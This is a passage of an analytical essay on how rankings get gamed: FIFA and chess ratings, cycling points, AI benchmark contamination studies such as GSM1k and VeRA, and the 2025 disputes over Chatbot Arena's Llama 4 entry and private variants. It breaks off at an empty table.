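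Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, recomputed the ratings from June 2018 to October 2021. In 124 matches, the exception that stops teams losing points in knockout rounds, or the special scoring of penalty shoot-outs, added 1,739 points to a total of 254,680. The increase was under 1%, but most of it went to the strongest teams. Belgium, then ranked first, had been spared a loss of 85 points for four knockout defeats, two to France and two to Italy. Without the exception, Belgium would have been third, behind Brazil and France. *The allocation of FIFA World Cup slots* (2023) describes a possible vicious circle in which confederations with many World Cup places stay dominant because they send more teams to the knockout rounds, where their ratings can't fall.

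Szczecinski and Roatis also recommend dropping the importance weights, which they found made the ratings worse at predicting results. Part of the problem was step size, since in one of their tests FIFA's weights did as well as equal weights once all the steps were made larger. But they judged the weights only by prediction, and low weights for friendlies also limit how much a team can gain by choosing its matches carefully. Federations choose their opponents for friendlies, while the draw decides them for qualifiers and tournaments.

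The lower weight of friendlies matters because the formula ignores home advantage. Cea and colleagues estimate that a home team is evenly matched with a visitor ranked about 30 places higher. If playing at home raises a team's true expected result from 0.5 to 0.6, each home friendly in an official window earns it one undeserved point on average. If friendlies had the same weight as qualifiers, it would earn two and a half.

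### Chess ratings from closed pools and arranged games

A chess rating only has meaning relative to the other players in the pool. Elo moves points between players, so if a group plays almost entirely among themselves, nothing ties their ratings to anyone else's. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, organized games among inmates and by 1996 had one of the highest ratings in the United States, above 2700. He kept gaining points by beating new inmates, who entered the pool with ratings of their own. The American chess federation later changed its rules. Bloodgood denied manipulating his rating, and it would have risen the same way in either case, because a prisoner has little choice of opponents.

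The Romanian chess player Alexandru Crișan reached the top 50 in the late 1990s with results that other players suspected were invented. In 2001 he scored half a point from nine games at a strong tournament in Slovenia, which in effect tested his rating the way fresh questions test an AI model's benchmark score.

More recently, players have arranged games to reach the Candidates tournament, whose winner plays for the world championship. FIDE, the world federation, has given one place to the highest-rated player not otherwise qualified, subject to a minimum number of games. In 2022 Ding Liren of China had the rating but had hardly played during the pandemic, so the Chinese federation quickly organized more than two dozen games for him. He did nothing to earn a rating he didn't deserve. (He won the world championship the next year.)

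Alireza Firouzja's case in December 2023 was more awkward. He was rated slightly below Wesley So, and the place would go to whoever was higher on the January list. A club in Chartres arranged matches for him against much lower-rated grandmasters, but FIDE declined to rate them. He then won all seven games at an open tournament in Rouen and overtook So. His opponents there were also much weaker than he was, but other people could enter the tournament, and FIDE counted it.

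For the 2026 Candidates, FIDE replaced the single rating list with a player's average rating over six months. A player who gains ten points just before the last list raises that average by only 1.7. FIDE also required 40 rated games, which keeps players from protecting a high rating by not playing, but this requirement led to the next dispute.

### The 400-point rule

By September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, needed more games. He entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships and won all 11 of his rated games, against opponents rated no higher than 2250. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that he gained nine points.

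Under Elo he should have gained far less. But FIDE counted any difference of more than 400 points as exactly 400, and its table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92 at that distance. With *K* at 10, as it is for top players, a win was always worth at least 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points, and eleven wins 8.8. Against an opponent 600 points weaker, the two methods compare like this:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Score needed to break even |
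|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference capped at 400 | +0.8 | −4.2 | −9.2 | 92% |
| Full difference | +0.2 | −4.8 | −9.8 | 98% |

A player who scores 98% against such opponents gains an average of 0.6 rating points a game because of the cap. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, calls this "farming". The cap is meant to make open tournaments less risky for strong players.

From 1 October 2025, FIDE removed the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said Nakamura had triggered the change, but that at least five other players at that level had regularly used the rule in 2024 and 2025. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* also quotes the grandmaster David Howell, who called the reform short-sighted and said farming had never been a big issue. He also called the cut-off random, and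 he has a point, because a player rated 2649 still gets 0.8 points for beating someone 600 points weaker, while a player rated 2650 gets 0.2.

In his next event after the amendment, in Canada, Nakamura scored five wins and a draw but lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Under the old cap he would have lost about 0.2. The amendment removed the rating points but not the incentive that had sent him to Louisiana, because the games still counted towards the 40 he needed. He later qualified.

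FIDE acted within weeks, but it had earlier reopened the loophole itself. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* lists the versions:

| In force | Treatment of differences above 400 |
|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2021 | Count as 400 |
| 1 January 2022 to 29 February 2024 | Count as 400, but for only one game per tournament |
| 1 March 2024 to 30 September 2025 | Count as 400, without limit |
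| From 1 October 2025 | Count as 400 below 2650; count in full from 2650 up |

Under the 2022 version, a player who beat ten very weak opponents in one tournament benefited from the cap in only one of those games. FIDE's Council voted to restore unlimited use of the cap on 14 December 2023, the same month as Firouzja's matches, according to ChessBase India's *The new FIDE Rating and Title Regulations were approved*.

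FIDE had already tried another remedy in faster forms of chess. Its *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) provides that from 1 December 2024 a game between players 600 or more points apart isn't rated if either is above 2600. This removes the gain from farming without exposing the favourite to a large rating loss. But it also discards information, because the ratings should change when a weak player beats a grandmaster.

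### Cycling teams that raced for points

In professional cycling, the ranking decides which teams stay in the top division. The UCI, the sport's world federation, awards 18 WorldTour licences, which guarantee entry to the Tour de France and the other major races. For the licences starting in 2023, it ranked teams by the points they collected from 2020 through 2022, counting each team's ten best riders each season. A team that lost its licence could also lose its sponsor.

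The points table favored small races. Winning a stage of the Tour de France earned 120 points, while winning a third-tier one-day race against a far weaker field earned 125. By 2022, teams threatened with relegation were sending good riders to minor races, and some had several riders sprint for their own placings instead of working for one leader as usual. Lotto Soudal's sprinter Arnaud De Lie won nine races that year, none in the WorldTour.

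Lotto Soudal and Israel–Premier Tech still lost their places, and the UCI stood by the result although Israel–Premier Tech's owner had protested loudly against the system. It then changed the points table for 2023. A Tour stage win rose to 210 points and a win in one of the five great one-day races rose from 500 to 800, while a win in a third-tier race stayed at 125. The UCI also began to count 20 riders per team, so a team could no longer rely on a handful of scorers.

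Teams still had good reason to seek out races with weak fields. XDS Astana started 2025 far behind in the three-year standings, spent the season collecting points at every level, and kept its licence. Not all of this was gaming, because Astana also hired better riders and won often. A points table can set how much a small race is worth relative to a large one, but it can't easily adjust for the strength of the riders who enter. Elo does this automatically by using the opponents' ratings.

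The UCI revised the table three years after the first cycle began and less than a year after the season in which the tactic became obvious. Like FIFA, it waited until the contest in progress was over.

### Who makes use of a published formula

Public formulas helped both ranking bodies and contestants, sometimes in the same episode. Before the 2014 World Cup qualifying draw, an aspiring journalist with a home computer and a calculator noticed a mistake in FIFA's seeding. FIFA's correction moved the Faroe Islands up to Pot 5 and Wales down to the lowest pot. The Set Pieces' *Beating the system* suggests that the embarrassment made the Welsh association pay more attention to the mathematics. Four years later, Wales was in the top pot.

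Secrecy would probably not have stopped the federations with the most to gain from gaming the rankings. FIFA publishes every team's points, usually monthly, and a competent consultant can work out a good deal from how they change after each match. Secrecy would have been a greater obstacle to people with less money at stake. Szczecinski and Roatis had to get the importance FIFA assigned to each match from an unofficial website, because FIFA doesn't publish it. With those data they reproduced the ratings to within a fraction of a point and could then see that, between December 2019 and February 2020, Ivory Coast had lost two points and Zambia had gained two without either team playing, apparently because FIFA had removed an old match from its records.

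Corrections were rarely delayed because the flaw was hard to find. The way friendlies affected FIFA's rankings was public from 2006, and FIFA let it determine the seeds for two World Cups after websites had started to explain it. FIDE needed only weeks to make its correction in 2025, but that speed created a different problem for players. Nakamura had entered his tournaments under one rule, and by his next one a draw with a much weaker player lost him more rating points and a win gained him almost none.

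## Fresh-test studies of contamination and overfitting

Theory can give an upper limit on how much gaming adds to a benchmark score. To measure how much it actually adds, researchers write new questions of the same kind as the old ones. Models trained before the new questions existed can't have memorized them. The researchers then test the same models on both sets and compare their scores and rankings.

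The trouble is that the new questions may simply be harder. In the notation used earlier, a model's score on the old test is *q* + *b* + *g*. On the new test the gaming term disappears, but the shared error may change to *b*′ because the questions are easier or harder. The score therefore drops by

(*b* − *b*′) + *g*

One model's drop can't separate the two parts. With two models, subtracting B's drop from A's leaves *g*(A) − *g*(B), provided the harder questions cost both models the same. So a fresh test is better at detecting that one model gained more from gaming than another than at measuring how much either gained. If every developer had gamed the test equally, the result would look exactly like a harder test. (Some new versions also correct faulty questions, as the corrected version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath does, and that changes scores too.)

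### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. Developers had been tuning models against both benchmarks for almost ten years, so they were good places to look for overfitting. The researchers drew new images from the original sources and gave the people who checked them the original instructions.

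On 10,000 new images, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With that many images, chance could account for only one or two points of each drop.

Overfitting should have left a recognizable pattern. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning, so their lead over earlier ones should have shrunk on new images. It grew instead. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in percent followed roughly

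new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

A model that scored 93% on the old images scored about 84% on the new ones, and a model that scored 98% on the old images scored about 93%. A five-point difference on the old test therefore corresponded to a difference of more than eight points on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, meaning that each additional point on the old test corresponded, on average, to 1.11 points on the new one.

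Recht and colleagues had direct evidence for their conclusion that the new images were harder, because they knew what share of paid workers had said each candidate image belonged to its class. When they matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones on this measure, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they used the images that workers had chosen most often, it rose by 2.1. The labels were correct in both cases, but this seemingly minor choice of images moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as separated all the networks since AlexNet.

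They also offer a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and keep the order. Suppose each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy rises with *s* whatever the values of μ and σ, so the order stays the same. With σ = 1, networks with skills of 2 and 1.5 score 86% and 76% when μ is 0.5, and 76% and 64% when μ is 1. The harder test widens the gap, as the new CIFAR-10 images did.

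Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would not have changed the slope.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle's competitions mostly avoid the problem of harder questions, because they usually split the test set at random into a public part and a private part, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

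"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores nearly matched across the full range of submissions, and in the exception the split wasn't truly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, which contestants had probably tuned the most, the gap was typically around one percentage point or less. Two more competitions had larger gaps in this group. One had only 90 items in its public test set, and the other used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

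The gaps between the two scores were larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions. This suggests some overfitting, but too little to matter unless the leaders are very close.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't show whether they do, because Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit, and that limit may be one reason they found so little overfitting. The study also provides no evidence about contamination, because Kaggle withheld the answers.

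### GSM1k

Contamination became a much bigger worry with language models, because developers train them on text from all over the web. GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school mathematics problems, was among the most popular tests of these models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. The company named the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

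They checked in several ways that the new problems were no harder:

- People who hadn't written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 old ones in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
- When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. (This is a weak check, since such old models can hardly solve either.)

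The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to drop more, which fits the idea that they had memorized some of the questions. But the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

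Even the models with large drops could do some mathematics. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

The leading models may have had clean training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If the second explanation is right, a fresh test can't reveal contamination in a model that is good enough to solve the questions anyway.

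### New versions of competition problems

By 2025 leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K, so researchers had to look for overfitting on harder tests. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, used AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They had a language model turn each problem into a program with three parts:

1. A question with blanks, such as how many apples Alice has left if she starts with *n* and gives *k* to Bob.
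2. A generator that picks valid values for the blanks.
3. Code that computes the answer, here *n* − *k*.

The program has to reproduce the known answer to the original problem, and can then produce any number of new versions. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did the same with GSM8K and with Beyond-AIME, a set of hard problems that fewer people use.

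| Test | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (the same, for a year longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the new AIME problems from both years. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since scores on the other two tests, which went through the same process, barely changed. Scores on AIME 2024 also dropped about twice as much as scores on AIME 2025 when the researchers used other language models to write the programs.

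This is good evidence, but the comparison tests contain different problems. The numbers in a competition problem are often chosen with care, and a shortcut may no longer work when they change. In the failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, a model carried over a feature of the original problem, such as a square grid, to a case where it no longer applied. The model might have memorized the problem, or it might just have assumed without checking that the feature still applied. Each year has only 30 original problems, so the seven-point difference between the two drops amounts to about two problems. The published margin of error for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation among the models, not among the problems.

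As a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues propose repeating the exercise with problems from a competition held after all the models were trained. If familiarity is the cause, new versions of those problems should be no harder for the models than the originals.

The method appeals to a custodian because it is cheap. The programs cost about $11 per AIME problem and about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K problems. But they only work where code can compute the answer, which rules out essays and proofs.

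### Sorting old questions by date and similarity

Researchers can also sort existing questions by how likely a model is to have seen them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites two examples from programming. LiveCodeBench collects problems in dated batches, so anyone can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Jimenez and colleagues did something similar with SWE-bench in 2023.

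Models may score lower on later problems because those problems are harder, but comparing models with different training cut-off dates helps to rule this out. If programming contest setters began writing harder problems in May, every model's score should fall in May, whereas if the models had memorized older problems, each model's score should fall after its own cut-off date. A benchmark's custodian usually has to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, and the developer may have added newer data in a later round of training.

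In the other example, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) sorted the questions in two tests, HumanEval and MBPP, by their similarity to the models' training data. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between results on the most and least similar questions. Much of this difference may come from how common the tasks are rather than from leaked answers. A task that resembles a lot of code on the web is a common one, and models, like people, should do better on common tasks.

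*FlexiSLM* (2026) reports that the speech model's developers searched their own training data and found exact copies of 20% of the questions in one test and 36% in another. Removing those questions lowered most models' overall scores but left every model's rank unchanged. One of the copied questions was about the capital of New Zealand. A model could easily answer it without having seen the test, and many quiz-writers could have come up with it independently.

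Comparing a famous test with a lesser-known look-alike takes the least work, but it is easy to misinterpret. The 16 models in Cheng and colleagues' study scored 26 points higher on AIME 2024 than on Beyond-AIME. Someone might suspect contamination, but Beyond-AIME's problems are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, and that could explain most of the gap. The look-alike needs a check on difficulty like the one for GSM1k. (OpenAI took a more direct approach with SWE-bench Verified, and probed models for memorized answers.)

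*SSP-Bench* (2026) suggests a way to diagnose why two tests rank models differently. If the disagreement comes from particular types of question, the tests probably differ in content. If it is spread evenly, the cause more likely lies in the models. This is a reasonable first check, although training a model on one leaked part of a test would also concentrate the disagreement.

### When the order holds and when it changes

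Moritz Hardt, who helped to devise the Ladder and worked on the Kaggle study, argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when their scores are misleading. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings their "primary scientific export". He cites ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers matched to ImageNet in size but otherwise made as different from it as they could. They trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same order as on ImageNet. If developers had merely fitted their designs to ImageNet's pictures, the order should have changed.

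Results on the rebuilt ImageNet also support him, though less well at the very top of the ranking. The leading model fell to third and the fourth rose to first. The two had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. A developer who wants to advertise first place would care a great deal about this change, though it hardly matters to someone looking for a good network.

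Language models have changed places more dramatically. On AIME 2024, the rank correlation between the original problems and the new versions was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Some of this is probably noise, because a model that solves 85% of 30 problems has a standard error of up to 6.5 points, enough to pass several rivals in a close field. But MiniMax M2 also had the largest drop on AIME 2025, which makes luck a less likely explanation in its case. (Some of the researchers worked at ByteDance, which had three models of its own among the 16.)

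*CoEval* (2026) describes a deliberate reversal in which researchers trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions, then compared it with GPT-4o mini.

| Model | The 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model scores higher on the memorized questions but seven points lower on the fresh ones. The second result is less certain, because seven points is little more than one standard error on 100 questions. The effect of memorization is clearer. The small model did about 10 points worse on the fresh questions before the training and 26 points worse afterwards, so memorization accounts for about 16 points.

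The training also raised the small model's score on the fresh questions by 21 points. The model may have learned some science or just how to answer this kind of question, and a fresh test can't show which.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt expects the order to be less reliable for language models. ImageNet contestants mostly trained their models on the same images, but language model developers choose their own data, and some choose data that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider the practice, which doesn't require the actual test questions, acceptable or at least unavoidable.

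They fitted the following equation to the scores of 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training on similar questions, and θ fell to half a point on both tests.

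Another experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage came from practice with the format rather than from memorized questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the probability a model assigns to each possible answer for scoring, and newer models had no advantage on them. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU, the newer models did have an advantage. If they had memorized the questions, they should probably have had an advantage in both formats.

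In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used equal preparation to rank 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues analyze this protocol under the name tune-before-test. On average, two benchmarks put roughly 76% of model pairs in the same order without equal preparation and 88% with it. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, uses the same protocol to rank models.

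Better agreement doesn't prove that the new ranking is more accurate. Giving models the same training may reveal ability that differences in preparation had hidden, but it may also erase real differences in what developers had taught them. For GSM8K, the extra training in the 2025 study used about 600,000 examples, which is closer to teaching mathematics than to familiarizing models with the test.

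The choice of training material also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source. Their own method needs no training set:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, to learn the format.
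2. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that developers had trained further in reasoning. Those versions had led the original by an average of 27 points, but under this method the lead almost vanished. The 27-point figure comes from results in the developers' own papers, so differences in test harness may explain some of it. One version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models score the same.

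None of these studies could include the closed models at the top of most leaderboards, and the largest model in the 2025 study had 70 billion parameters.

### Accidental and deliberate contamination

Clarivate makes a similar comparison when it ranks journals with and without self-citations. This is easier than running a fresh test because Clarivate recomputes the impact factor from citations it already has, so it knows exactly how far a journal moves. A fresh test uses new questions, so differences in difficulty and noise can also change the scores.

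Some kinds of gaming, such as exploiting a fault in the harness or practicing the test's format, still work when the questions are new. Conversely, a model's score may drop on a fresh test without any contamination if its developer published only the luckiest of several variants.

Neither comparison shows intent. Clarivate's figures would have looked the same if the editors of the two history journals had arranged the survey article that inflated their impact factors. A model's score drop on fresh questions also looks the same whether the contamination was deliberate or accidental. A custodian can correct the ranking without knowing which happened by publishing the score on the fresh questions. To justify a penalty for cheating, however, it would need evidence such as training records or internal messages, which the developer holds.

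## Voting records from a live AI leaderboard

A test becomes less reliable once developers have seen it, so anyone who relies on fresh tests has to keep producing new questions. Chatbot Arena, which began in May 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, has its users supply the questions. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. LMArena (2025) counted over 3 million votes and more than 400 models by May 2025.

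### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Users learn which two models they are comparing only after they choose an answer or declare a tie. Each comparison is called a battle, and Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.

Each score has a margin of error, so Arena publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could have. If neighbouring models are three points apart and every score has a margin of five points either way, the model in tenth place has a rank spread of 7 to 13, because its margin overlaps with those of the three models directly above it and the three directly below.

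Voters may also prefer an answer for its length or layout. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ(A) − θ(B) + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + β₄*x*₄

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, bold passages or list items. Each β, which Arena estimates from the votes, measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. If a model wins mainly because its answers are longer, the formula attributes those wins to length and not to the model. It can overcorrect, since a good answer may be long because it has more to explain. It also does not adjust for anything outside the four features, such as emoticons and flattery.

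LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explains why its founders expected this design to resist contamination. Unlike a fixed test, Arena constantly receives new prompts from real people, and it has no answer key to leak because users judge the answers. But a developer can learn what users tend to ask and what kind of answer they tend to like.

### The Llama 4 launch

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta cited a leaderboard score of 1417 for a version of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers soon discovered that Meta had entered a version optimized for conversation, which was different from the one it had released.

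Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In these battles, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Style control moved it from second place to fifth. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which was in 32nd place by 12 April.

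The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models have nearly the same score. But the customization evidently raised the model's rank by much more than the three places it lost under style control. Either the customized version's answers were better in substance as well as style, or style control missed much of what voters liked about them.

It's less clear that Meta broke a rule. As heise online points out, Arena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena promised to update the leaderboard's policies and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist,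 later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The customized model may have deserved second place as a model people enjoyed talking to, but readers thought its score belonged to the model they could download. Counting votes more carefully wouldn't have prevented this, so Arena needed a rule about which model a developer may enter.

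### Private variants and withdrawn scores

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism. It combined several sets of records covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they started the project after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena also had interests to protect, since it depends on the large developers for models and, more recently, for revenue.

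Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. The three months also included a major launch, so they are weak evidence of how many variants Meta normally tests.

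Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by publishing only the best variant. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

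The two sides were partly measuring different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6, so most of the simulated gain probably comes from real differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the best variant is also more useful elsewhere, but less reassuring if the variants differ mainly in how well they suit Arena's voters, as the Llama 4 versions may have.

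Arena's reply also shows that its listing rule gave luck more influence than necessary. Arena had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A published score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that led the developer to choose that variant. With 27 equally good variants and 2,000 votes each, the highest score would be 15 or 16 points too high on average. An extra 2,000 votes for that variant would halve the error, and an extra 6,000 would reduce it to about 4 points. Arena is right that the bias fades, but it is largest at launch, when developers advertise their scores.

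Singh and colleagues tried the tactic on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of any difference. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the 1069 and withdraws the 1052 still gains 8.5 points over their average by luck. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

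They also disagree about whether Arena had a secret policy that favoured large developers. Arena says it published its rules for private testing in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests its earlier policy hadn't made this clear. The lack of private variants from academic laboratories could result from either unequal treatment or a lack of interest.

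Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* complains that Arena's first replies skipped the most important point, that developers could withdraw their weaker scores. He wanted a footnote for any first-place model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

### Who receives the users' prompts

Every battle also gives the developers of the two models a real user's prompt. A developer that runs its own model sees all the prompts sent to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

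One reason is that Arena showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The extra votes don't in themselves raise a model's score, because they only make its Bradley-Terry estimate more precise, but they do give the developer more data. Private testing also gives developers more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from testing one variant to three.

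Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that people can download under more restrictive licences. Together, these make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Past prompts are useful to a developer because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including close paraphrases. Most prompts were still new each month, but fewer than the founders had hoped. Recent data are especially valuable because users' habits change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%.

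To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
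|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so doubling a model's win rate there doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its ranking is 98.6% correlated with Arena's, but that correlation may weaken once developers train for the test, as Goodhart's law suggests.

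Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without improving on a multiple-choice exam. Prompts from a different chat service would have been a better comparison. Arena's users do have unusual interests, though. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

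### Models that stopped appearing

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles without any announcement. This had happened to 80% of closed models and 88% or 89% of open ones, a fairly modest difference. Arena didn't dispute the total in its point-by-point reply, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

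Removing a model can also distort the scores of those that remain. Bradley-Terry compares models partly through their common opponents, which works only if the battles all test the same thing. Singh and colleagues simulated four models in 1,000 battles mostly on one task, followed by 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, it missed most of the battles on the task that suited it, and the final order of all four models changed. The simulation used only four models and a sharp contrast between tasks, so it can't show how much removals distorted Arena's real ranking.

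Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. This evens out the influence of models with many votes and models with few, but it can't supply the votes a retired model never received on newer prompts.

### Arena's present rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. Several of its rules respond directly to the events of 2025:

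| Criticism | Present rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
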